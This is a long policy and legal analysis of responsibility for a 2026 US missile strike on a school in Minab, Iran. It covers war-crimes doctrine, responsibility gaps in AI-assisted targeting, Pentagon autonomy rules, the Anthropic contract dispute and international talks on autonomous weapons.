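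Supervisors could test whether that is happening by slipping files they know to be wrong into the review queue. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 such files, the estimated catch rate would be 70 percent, with a plausible range from about 56 to 81 percent. The test would have to include buildings whose use has changed but whose files look consistent. If it included only visible errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70 percent for the reviewers in the example above, who each catch about 14 percent of all the errors when 16 of the 20 are hidden. Supervisors would also need a dependable way to remove every planted target before anyone could strike it.

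## Who can be held responsible

Even a much better review process would let some wrong targets through, and someone would have to decide who was to blame. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had committed a war crime in the Minab strike. That conclusion is about the country's responsibility rather than any individual's, and some lawyers who also consider the strike unlawful doubt that an international court could convict anyone for it.

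### Intent, recklessness, negligence and honest mistake

Suppose a commander approves the strike on the warehouse that has become a clinic, and the patients die. Criminal law treats him differently depending on what he knew and how carefully he checked. If he knows about the clinic and wants it destroyed, he acts with intent. If he realizes that civilians may well have moved in and strikes without finding out, he is reckless. If the thought never occurs to him but a careful officer would have checked, he is negligent. If he checks properly and finds no sign of the clinic, he has made an honest and reasonable mistake.

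A strike can also break the law of war without being a war crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) gives the example of a state that denies musical instruments to prisoners of war, which violates the Third Geneva Convention but is apparently not punished by any war crimes law. Failure to take feasible precautions is a more serious case. Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), recalls that the drafters of the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, deliberately did not make this failure a crime because they thought the standard too vague to justify punishment.

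The Rome Statute criminalizes intentionally attacking civilian objects, and it normally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that even gross negligence is not enough. The people who aimed at the school in Minab meant to hit that building, but to be guilty of this crime they must also have known it was civilian. A mistake of fact is a defense if it removes that knowledge. The statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so the defense covers even a careless officer who sincerely believed the building was a military target.

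Other courts have set a lower standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", the word the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol uses for its gravest crimes. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, relies on this case and on the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who gave the example of a person who shells a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians without wanting to kill them. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, acknowledges that not all legal experts accept recklessness as sufficient.

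In defining war crimes, the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It still decided that the strikes were not war crimes, because it typically reserved that term for intentional acts. The same conduct could therefore be a war crime before an international tribunal but not in an American investigation.

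American doctrine also judges attackers by the information available to them at the time, assessed in good faith. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948 when it acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unjustified destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

For Minab, much depends on which information counts as "available." Anyone could view the school's website online, but it does not seem to have been in the target file. If only the file counts, an attacker is in a stronger legal position when the file contains less. The duty of precaution exists partly to prevent this, by requiring the attacker to look for information missing from the file.

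### From the analyst to the lawyer

The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 would face little criminal liability. Nothing published suggests the analyst knew of a planned strike on the building, so it would be hard to show that the analyst consciously accepted the risk of one. If the analyst's job included correcting the official database, a supervisor could still ask why the note went no further. Whoever first labeled the building as military probably did nothing wrong, because the label seems to have been true at the time.

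The people who kept the database had a clearer duty. Just Security suggests charging military personnel with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

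This charge fits the reported facts better than a war crime charge does, but Just Security notes that it applies only to uniformed personnel. A civilian at the DIA would more likely face workplace penalties like those the CIA imposed after Belgrade. Investigators would also have to trace the failure to a particular person, and several people may have been in charge of the Minab record in the ten years after it became false. If each followed official priorities that ranked Iran's navy near the bottom, whoever set those priorities is at least partly responsible for the failure.

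Software makers have strong protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned because the escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

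Courts have also blocked claims that arise from combat. Relatives of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Families from Minab who sued Palantir would probably face the same defense.

Palantir could also point out that, by CNN's account, the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts that the Iranian records were old. Palantir's position under *Boyle* would be weaker if it had known that the platform made old records look current and had not told the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence of that. The Pentagon can demand changes or end a contract without going to court, but it then has to admit that it bought or used a faulty product.

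A reviewer at CENTCOM could face a dereliction charge for approving the label without a required check. The defense would depend on whether the reviewer's superiors had made that check possible. A reviewer who had a recent image and half an hour to study it would have a poor excuse for missing a fence and three entrances. But if a superior had allowed only two minutes, the reviewer could argue that the orders left no time for the check, and a court might then examine the superior's conduct instead.

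According to Just Security, a military lawyer's review based on the outdated label would not have exposed the error, and this was a failure of the system, not of the lawyer. That is fair if the lawyer had no reason to doubt the label. But precaution is a legal duty, so a lawyer who knew that many of the records were years old should have advised the commander to have them checked. Even bad advice is unlikely to make the lawyer criminally liable, because the lawyer does not make the decision.

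The sailors who launched the missiles have the strongest defense. Rona explains that subordinates who follow orders are criminally liable only if they know the orders are unlawful, or if the orders are manifestly unlawful, such as an order to kill prisoners. A sailor cannot tell from a set of coordinates that a strike is unlawful.

### Commanders and political leaders

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the superior fails to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so a commander is not liable under it if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

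Under the Rome Statute's doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be held responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew of it or should have known in the circumstances. Civilian superiors, such as a defense secretary, must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Just Security mistakenly gives this stricter test as the one for commanders. A general could therefore be held responsible under the doctrine more easily than Hegseth, but neither could be unless a subordinate had committed a crime.

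A commander can also be guilty because of his or her own conduct, even if no one else is guilty. According to a March analysis in Just Security, published before the public knew of any warnings, liability was unlikely unless someone had specifically told commanders that the school was wrongly classified. In July, CNN reported that commanders had bypassed alerts about old Iranian records. Those alerts were too general to meet that condition, but the report strengthens the case for recklessness, because a commander who had seen them could not claim to have assumed that the files were current.

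Which precautions are feasible also depends on rank. Kumar quotes legal commentators who argue that a step beyond a junior commander's authority may be feasible for a senior one, so the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels. An officer preparing one strike could not order the intelligence agencies to re-check a thousand targets, but the head of CENTCOM could have asked them to do so or delayed the strikes.

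Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. Hegseth has called rules of engagement "stupid" and promised "maximum lethality" over "tepid legality". A prosecutor could use those words as evidence only after showing that they led to changes in the rules and that those changes led to the strike. Nobody has shown this publicly, and the database was out of date long before Hegseth took office.

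Few courts could try such a case. The ICC lacks jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The case could instead be tried under American law, because the War Crimes Act covers violations of some articles of the 1907 Hague Convention. One of these articles requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings during a bombardment. Rona argues that this makes failing to take adequate precautions a crime under American law.

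Rona's reading is open to challenge. The article lists buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity, but not schools, so he has to argue that a school in an Islamic republic counts as one of them. American courts often resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Just Security looks at a different part of the same act, one that punishes murder and intentionally causing serious bodily harm. It notes an exception for collateral damage and lawful attacks.

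If Rona is right, a future administration could still prosecute, because the act allows the death penalty for war crimes that cause death and so no limitation period applies. He expects no criminal investigation under the present administration. Other countries can sometimes try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, so suspects could be at risk when they travel.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible under international law when its armed forces violate an obligation, even if no guilty individual has been identified. For Minab, it would be enough to show that American forces struck the school and that the United States had not taken the precautions the law required. It would not matter whether the decisive failure occurred at the DIA, at CENTCOM or between them. Human Rights Watch's March statement, *Iran*, says that a government responsible for such a violation must make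 full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

It is hard to find a body that can order a state to pay compensation for a mistaken strike. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both states have accepted its authority in some form. Iran sued there over the airliner that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down. In 1996 the United States settled and paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability. It also paid China $28 million for the damage from its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured there.

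These payments show that a state can compensate victims without first identifying a culprit. But in both cases another government pressed the claim. Kumar describes the Pentagon's usual payments to civilians as voluntary, with no admission of wrongdoing and no attempt to meet international standards for reparation. A family whose government will not or cannot negotiate for it depends on the Pentagon's willingness to pay.

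### Outside findings on Minab

Amnesty International (2026) examined more than 30 satellite images and found that the attack hit the school and 12 structures in the neighboring compound, which it identifies as the base of a Revolutionary Guard missile brigade. The nearest of those structures was about 74 meters from the school, which is further evidence that the school was not hit by a stray missile. The base was a lawful target, so the legal dispute is about why the attackers included the school among the targets.

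Researchers at Human Rights Watch also saw an impact on the roof of a medical clinic in the compound, Kumar writes. According to Amnesty International, the clinic belonged to the Guard navy's health service and stood behind its own wall. Medical facilities are generally protected even if they belong to a military. If CENTCOM's list treated the clinic as an ordinary base building too, more than one entry was wrong, which would suggest that nobody had properly checked the whole compound.

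The UN mission reported on 17 September. It had asked the United States for information and meetings but received no reply, according to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026). The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. Its central finding, quoted in Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), was that the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission judged this worse than negligence.

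Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. The mission concluded that the attackers had aimed at the building and were reckless about whether it was civilian, but did not conclude that they knew they were attacking children.

Reuters also wrote that, according to the mission, American forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Neither Lotz nor Anzalone mentions this, and it fits poorly with the reports that the target came from an old list. If true, it would have given planners a reason to hurry, but they would still have had to check what the building was.

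The main outside assessments agree about precautions much more than about intent.

| Assessment | Precautions | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, March | Not taken | Gross negligence if planners did not know it was a school; reckless if they knew and struck without precautions |
| Human Rights Watch, March | Not taken | A war crime if individuals acted deliberately or recklessly |
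| Just Security, March | Not taken | Well short of intent on the facts then known; dereliction of duty is more realistic |
| Rona, March | Almost certainly not taken | No evidence of intent; a crime under US law, but doubtful under international law |
| UN mission, September | Not taken | Reckless, and therefore a war crime |

Amnesty International considered that planners either had not identified the school or knew about it. The UN mission's finding falls between these possibilities, since someone can be unaware of a school and still know that the record is too old to trust. Reports in July that commanders bypassed warnings make this middle case more plausible than it was in March. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based experts on international law said in April that the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

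The assessments also differ on the duty of distinction. Just Security considers a strike on a civilian building a violation on its face, although American doctrine accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief. Rona doubts that the attackers violated distinction if they honestly believed that the school was part of the base. This disagreement matters less for the United States as a state, because it is responsible for failing to take precautions under either view.

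Just Security notes that an attacker has to stop if it becomes clear that a target is civilian, so investigators should establish whether anyone assessed the first impact before the next missile arrived. If the missiles landed less than a minute apart, as the teacher said, nobody had time to assess it. The planners would still have had to decide beforehand to send several missiles without pausing.

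Both lawyers who reviewed the UN report in September found weaknesses in it. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the report's legal reasoning, although its author calls the war an American and Israeli act of aggression and has no doubt that both countries committed war crimes in it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

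One difficulty is the crime the mission chose, launching an indiscriminate attack. The missiles hit particular buildings precisely, but such an attack can still be indiscriminate because the legal definition includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The school was not a military objective, but the attackers apparently believed it was. Rona wrote in his March article that this charge normally applies to attackers who do not care what they hit. The mission's finding holds only if striking without checking, despite a known risk, amounts to not caring.

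A second difficulty is that the mission attributes recklessness to "the US", whereas a criminal court would need to find that state of mind in a person. The analyst knew that the site had changed but apparently not that anyone would strike it. The commanders reportedly knew that the records were old but not that this one described a school. Their combined knowledge can show that a government behaved recklessly, but a court could not convict any of them for what the others knew. The mission also applied a lower standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", than a criminal court would.

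### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Long before AI targeting, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson criticized two common ways of assigning responsibility. One places it on the person at the top. General McKenzie did this when he declared himself fully responsible for the Kabul strike, and nothing happened to him. The other spreads it over the whole group, as the Air Force inspector general did when he blamed the Kabul strike on an aggregate breakdown. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Ignorance does not excuse an official who could and should have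 found out the truth. On this view, an inquiry into Minab should be able to reach different verdicts on the analyst, the database managers and the commanders.

Other philosophers think that AI creates a new problem. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after its makers release it may act in ways that neither they nor its users could have foreseen, so nobody can fairly be blamed. An accountability gap, by contrast, can exist even when someone clearly deserves blame.

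In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon chose to commit an atrocity, it would be unfair to blame programmers who could not predict the choice or a commander who did not control it. He also argued that the machine cannot be held responsible, because punishing it would be meaningless. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of civilians, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

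One answer to Sparrow is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow's argument also applies only partly to the systems in Iran and Gaza, because people approved the strikes. The error in the published account of Minab, an outdated label in a database, is easy to understand and did not require a machine to behave unpredictably. Lavender is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because an officer may be unable to find out why a man received a high score, and the programmers could not have predicted his particular score. But people chose the threshold and decided to check only whether each target was male, and they could foresee that this would let mistakes through.

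Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system and the organization behind it, because the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

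The Pentagon's position that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI tools lawfully could create such a zone. If an officer has 20 seconds for each target, this position makes the officer answerable for errors that nobody could find in that time. There is little sign so far that operators are being blamed for Minab, since no one is known to have been penalized. Elish's warning would apply if the Pentagon punished the last reviewer and ignored the pace of work and the unconnected databases.

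The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake do not commit war crimes either, so a gap in accountability is an objection to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one. Heller also expects machines to target more accurately than people, because fear, anger and cognitive biases do not affect them in the same way.

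As a hypothetical example, suppose human planners hit 20 wrong buildings in 1,000 strikes, and investigators can blame a particular person for five of them, which leaves 15 for which nobody can be blamed. With software, suppose only ten of 1,000 strikes are wrong and a person is to blame for one, which leaves nine. The share of mistakes for which nobody can be blamed has risen from 75 to 90 percent, but their number has fallen. The software would do better under Heller's comparison. If the software also enables commanders to carry out 10,000 strikes instead of 1,000, at the same rates, the number of mistakes for which nobody can be blamed rises to 90.

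In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025; AWS means autonomous weapons systems), Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, agrees with Heller that a gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. Armed forces mostly combine people and software, and an error often comes from a series of linked mistakes by both. Programmers set a system's parameters, workers label its training data, and its output shapes what officers choose. Bo concludes that the law should examine errors of the whole system and rethink the main elements of criminal responsibility to suit such errors.

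The two Maven explanations of Minab, human error and excessive trust in AI, support Bo's point because they may describe different parts of one failure. A weaker form of Heller's point still holds, since accountability gaps existed before the software. But his comparison requires counting human and machine errors separately, which may be impossible if neither would have led to a strike on its own.

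Rona adds that people who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to prevent it, and he argues that AI weakens this reason by spreading responsibility more thinly. That effect could offset some of the gain in accuracy that Heller hopes for, though neither of them has measured it.

Rebecca Crootof proposes compensating victims without having to identify a guilty person. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody intended the violations. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict more generally, including harm from lawful attacks. Criminal courts would still punish people who commit war crimes.

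Under such a system, the families in Minab would not have to prove who failed to update the record or whether Maven had misled anyone. The Pentagon could not delay compensation by saying its investigation was incomplete. Having to pay for every mistake would also give a state a reason to spend money on checking targets. The main weakness is that states would have to agree to the system, and those that carry out the most strikes would have the most to lose. A rich state might also treat the payments as a cost of fighting, and a family could be paid without learning why the strike happened.

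### A measure of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to put a number on each person's part in a shared outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern start from the ordinary test of causation, whether the outcome would have been different if one person had acted differently. If it would not, they ask how many other things would have to change before that person's action became decisive. They call the smallest such number k and define the degree of responsibility as:

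1 / (1 + k)

Suppose three reviewers approve a strike that any one of them could have stopped. Each approval was decisive without any change to the others, so k is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so all three people can be fully responsible for the same strike. When officials say that no single person caused a disaster of this kind, the difficulty is that several people's decisions were each decisive.

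Now suppose two databases wrongly list a school as a military building, and staff will strike it if either database lists it that way. Correcting one database would prevent the strike only if someone also corrected the other. So k is 1 for each error, and each scores 1/2. The same calculation works for votes and for larger numbers of records.

| Situation | k | Score for each |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers approve; any one could have stopped the strike | 0 | 1 |
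| Two records are wrong; both needed correcting | 1 | 1/2 |
| A board of five approves unanimously; three votes were enough | 2 | 1/3 |
| Ten records are wrong; all needed correcting | 9 | 1/10 |

On the board, two other members would have to switch sides before one member's vote decided the result. In the last row, an organization that copies a mistake into ten databases lowers the score of every person who maintains one of them, even though the copies make the mistake harder to correct. A person's low score may therefore be as much a sign of bad system design as of innocence.

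For Minab, the published reports suggest several scores of 1. The school would probably have survived if someone had corrected the official record in 2019, if a reviewer had compared the label with a recent image, or if a commander had held back every file that nobody had re-checked. This assumes each step would have worked without the others. If a corrected record could have reached CENTCOM only through a database link that did not exist, correcting it would not have been enough.

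The score also doesn't depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a separate measure called blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they believed beforehand. In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

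The UN mission's phrase "substantial risk" could refer to the risk in one strike or across a whole list. Suppose a reviewer and a commander both believe that about 2 percent of their 1,000 files are wrong. A reviewer who skips a check that would have revealed any error in one file has about a 2 percent chance of being responsible for a mistaken strike. A commander who releases the entire list can expect about 20 mistaken strikes, and at least one is practically certain. The law of war judges attacks one by one, so a court might hesitate to call a 2 percent risk substantial, even if the commander knew the probable result of releasing the whole list.

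Neither number measures duty. The Iranian officials who put a school in a former base building also score 1, because no pupils would have been there without that decision. A parent who sent a child to school that morning gets the same score, though nobody would blame the parent for it. Amnesty International does criticize the officials, because the law of war requires a government to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. But a defender's failure to do so does not reduce the attacker's duty to verify the target.

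The measure also leaves out how much power each person had. A commander could have delayed the strike with a single order, while the analyst might have had to spend years pressing two agencies to connect their databases, with no authority over either. If each action would have saved the school, both people score 1.

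## Rules on human judgment and proposals to strengthen them

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment covers weapons, not the records that staff use to choose targets, so it gave the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab no power to delay the strike. President Trump ordered a revision of the rule in June 2026, Congress has been working on a law, and governments agreed in November to draft international rules. Most of this work focuses on weapons that can fire by themselves, but people approved the strike on the school.

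### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive also requires the armed services to test these weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons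 are exempt, as are some defensive systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

The phrase "appropriate levels" requires designers to give people an opportunity to use their judgment. It sets no minimum decision time or limit on how many targets one person may handle, and it does not require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive does not use it either. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision and co-authored the aircraft identification experiment, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Cooper's promise that humans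 will always make the final decision therefore goes beyond what the directive requires.

Flexible wording is reasonable because a ship's crew facing dozens of missiles cannot deliberate over each interception, while planners may have weeks to consider striking a building. One standard would suit neither, but the Pentagon could have set a separate minimum for each situation. Because it did not, an official can describe almost any amount of review as appropriate, and the directive provides no basis for showing that the official is wrong.

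### Why it largely misses targeting software

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System recommends targets but does not release weapons, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not apply to it.

A lawyer could argue, however, that Maven and the missiles count as one weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include the equipment and people that a weapon needs to work. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons also includes systems that point out potential targets to operators or rank selected ones, as Maven does. Under this reading, the requirements on testing and auditable data would apply to both Maven and the missiles. The senior review still would not apply, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

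Even on this broader reading, the directive mainly aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But at Minab, the missiles hit the intended building, and the error was in the file. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, but the directive's remedies concern how weapons behave and how people operate them, not whether a database entry is current.

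The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reproduced in the directive, cover all of the department's AI, which should include Maven. They call for personnel to use appropriate judgment and care, and for data sources to be auditable. However, an auditor can trace an entry to the right database and still find that it is false, and the principles contain no procedure for holding back a target when that happens.

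### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The new version is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to keep, define or remove the phrase about human judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

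As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive, although it could have issued one without releasing it, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to the rules.

Two other orders in the memorandum may matter more for targeting software. Trump gave a government committee and the White House budget office the same 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, a category much wider than weapons. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Either document could set requirements for Maven. A classified annex could too, but outsiders could not check whether anyone followed its requirements.

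The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. It mentions civilians in war zones only in its opening section, where it says that AI can enable precise operations that minimize harm to them.

Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. It was one of the few American rules for decision-support systems. It would not have helped at Minab, however, unless someone had questioned the label on the building.

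Congress may put some of the missing requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. A central repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

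The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concluded in July that important gaps remained in the proposals before Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December that draws on its own bill and one passed by the House in July. The provisions described here come from the June draft, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

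### The civilian-harm instruction

Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), is more relevant to what went wrong at Minab because it applies to harm from military operations whatever technology the forces use. It directs commands to plan ways of reducing civilian harm, assess reports of it and respond to the people affected.

It is unclear how much force the instruction still has. Such an instruction normally stays in effect until the Pentagon cancels or replaces it, but Hegseth has moved to repeal the civilian-protection requirements and has cut the staff who carried them out. Even if the instruction remains formally valid, the offices it depends on may have too few people to follow it. Repeal would not end the duty to take feasible precautions, which comes from the law of war, but it would remove much of the detail about who in the Pentagon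 must do what to fulfil that duty.

### Limits set by contract

A company can also restrict a military's use of its software through contract terms. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began.

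Amodei argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted the law, not a supplier, to determine what the military could do. The June memorandum added the practical argument that no company should be able to disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, but "any lawful use" is a weak limit because, as Lyngaas explained, the law does not say which steps of the kill chain a military may hand to AI.

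On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Two courts have since ruled on different parts of the dispute. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the government's measures illegal (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic, for example by telling military contractors to end unrelated business with it.

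In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice required by Congress. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

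Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have protected the school. A person approved the strike, so it was not autonomous warfare in the usual sense, and Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. The conditions have the same gap as Directive 3000.09.

Limits of this kind also last only as long as the customer needs the supplier, and the Pentagon has already replaced Claude in Maven. The June memorandum makes such limits riskier for other companies because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring took this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself refers to a company's ability to prevent the use of a system, disable it or alter it without approval. It is debatable whether a written ban on certain uses counts as preventing use, but few suppliers will want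 to risk their contracts to find out.

### International talks

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The decision, as reported, does not cover software that recommends targets to people, so the rules would apply to Maven and Lavender only if the negotiators widened their scope.

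*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision-support systems can influence several phases of targeting, including the choice of targets long before a mission begins. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack without anyone having a chance to object, whereas a decision-support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it.

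Lawyers worry about whether users can foresee and control what an autonomous weapon will do, whereas with decision-support software they worry that users will rely on it so heavily that they approve its output passively. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction between the two kinds of system can blur in practice. For example, strikes needed the approval of the officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, but he added almost no judgment of his own.

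Blanchard and Bruun offer governments three options: include decision support in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no special approach. The first would avoid the need for a new forum, but it would add a harder subject to negotiations that took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. A separate process could deal with questions such as review time and data quality, if enough governments wanted one. Taking no special approach would leave the matter to existing law and general discussions of military AI, such as the informal UN exchanges held in Geneva in June 2026. Blanchard and Bruun consider all three defensible and think the choice depends on political will.

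For a strike like the one on Minab, the content of the rules matters more than the forum that adopts them. A treaty could require human control over every AI recommendation and still allow an officer to approve a target based on an outdated file.

### Stopping an old record before the strike

CENTCOM's changes since Minab are the only proposals that the military has adopted. Maven now has functions that check for inconsistencies and signs of civilian use. The school had a website and business listings, so these functions could well have found it if they had existed in February. But The Yeshiva World reports that some defense officials and outside experts still fear deadly errors from outdated intelligence. The public description of the changes also includes no rule that a flag must stop a strike, so commanders who bypassed the earlier warnings could bypass the new ones too.

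Software checks would take too little time for speed to be a strong objection to them. If a program compared 1,000 sites with recent images and public maps overnight and flagged 50, analysts could review the flagged sites in 25 hours of work, at half an hour each. Secrecy is a better objection, because looking up addresses on a public website could reveal which buildings are on a target list. The military could avoid that by downloading map data for the whole country and searching it on its own computers.

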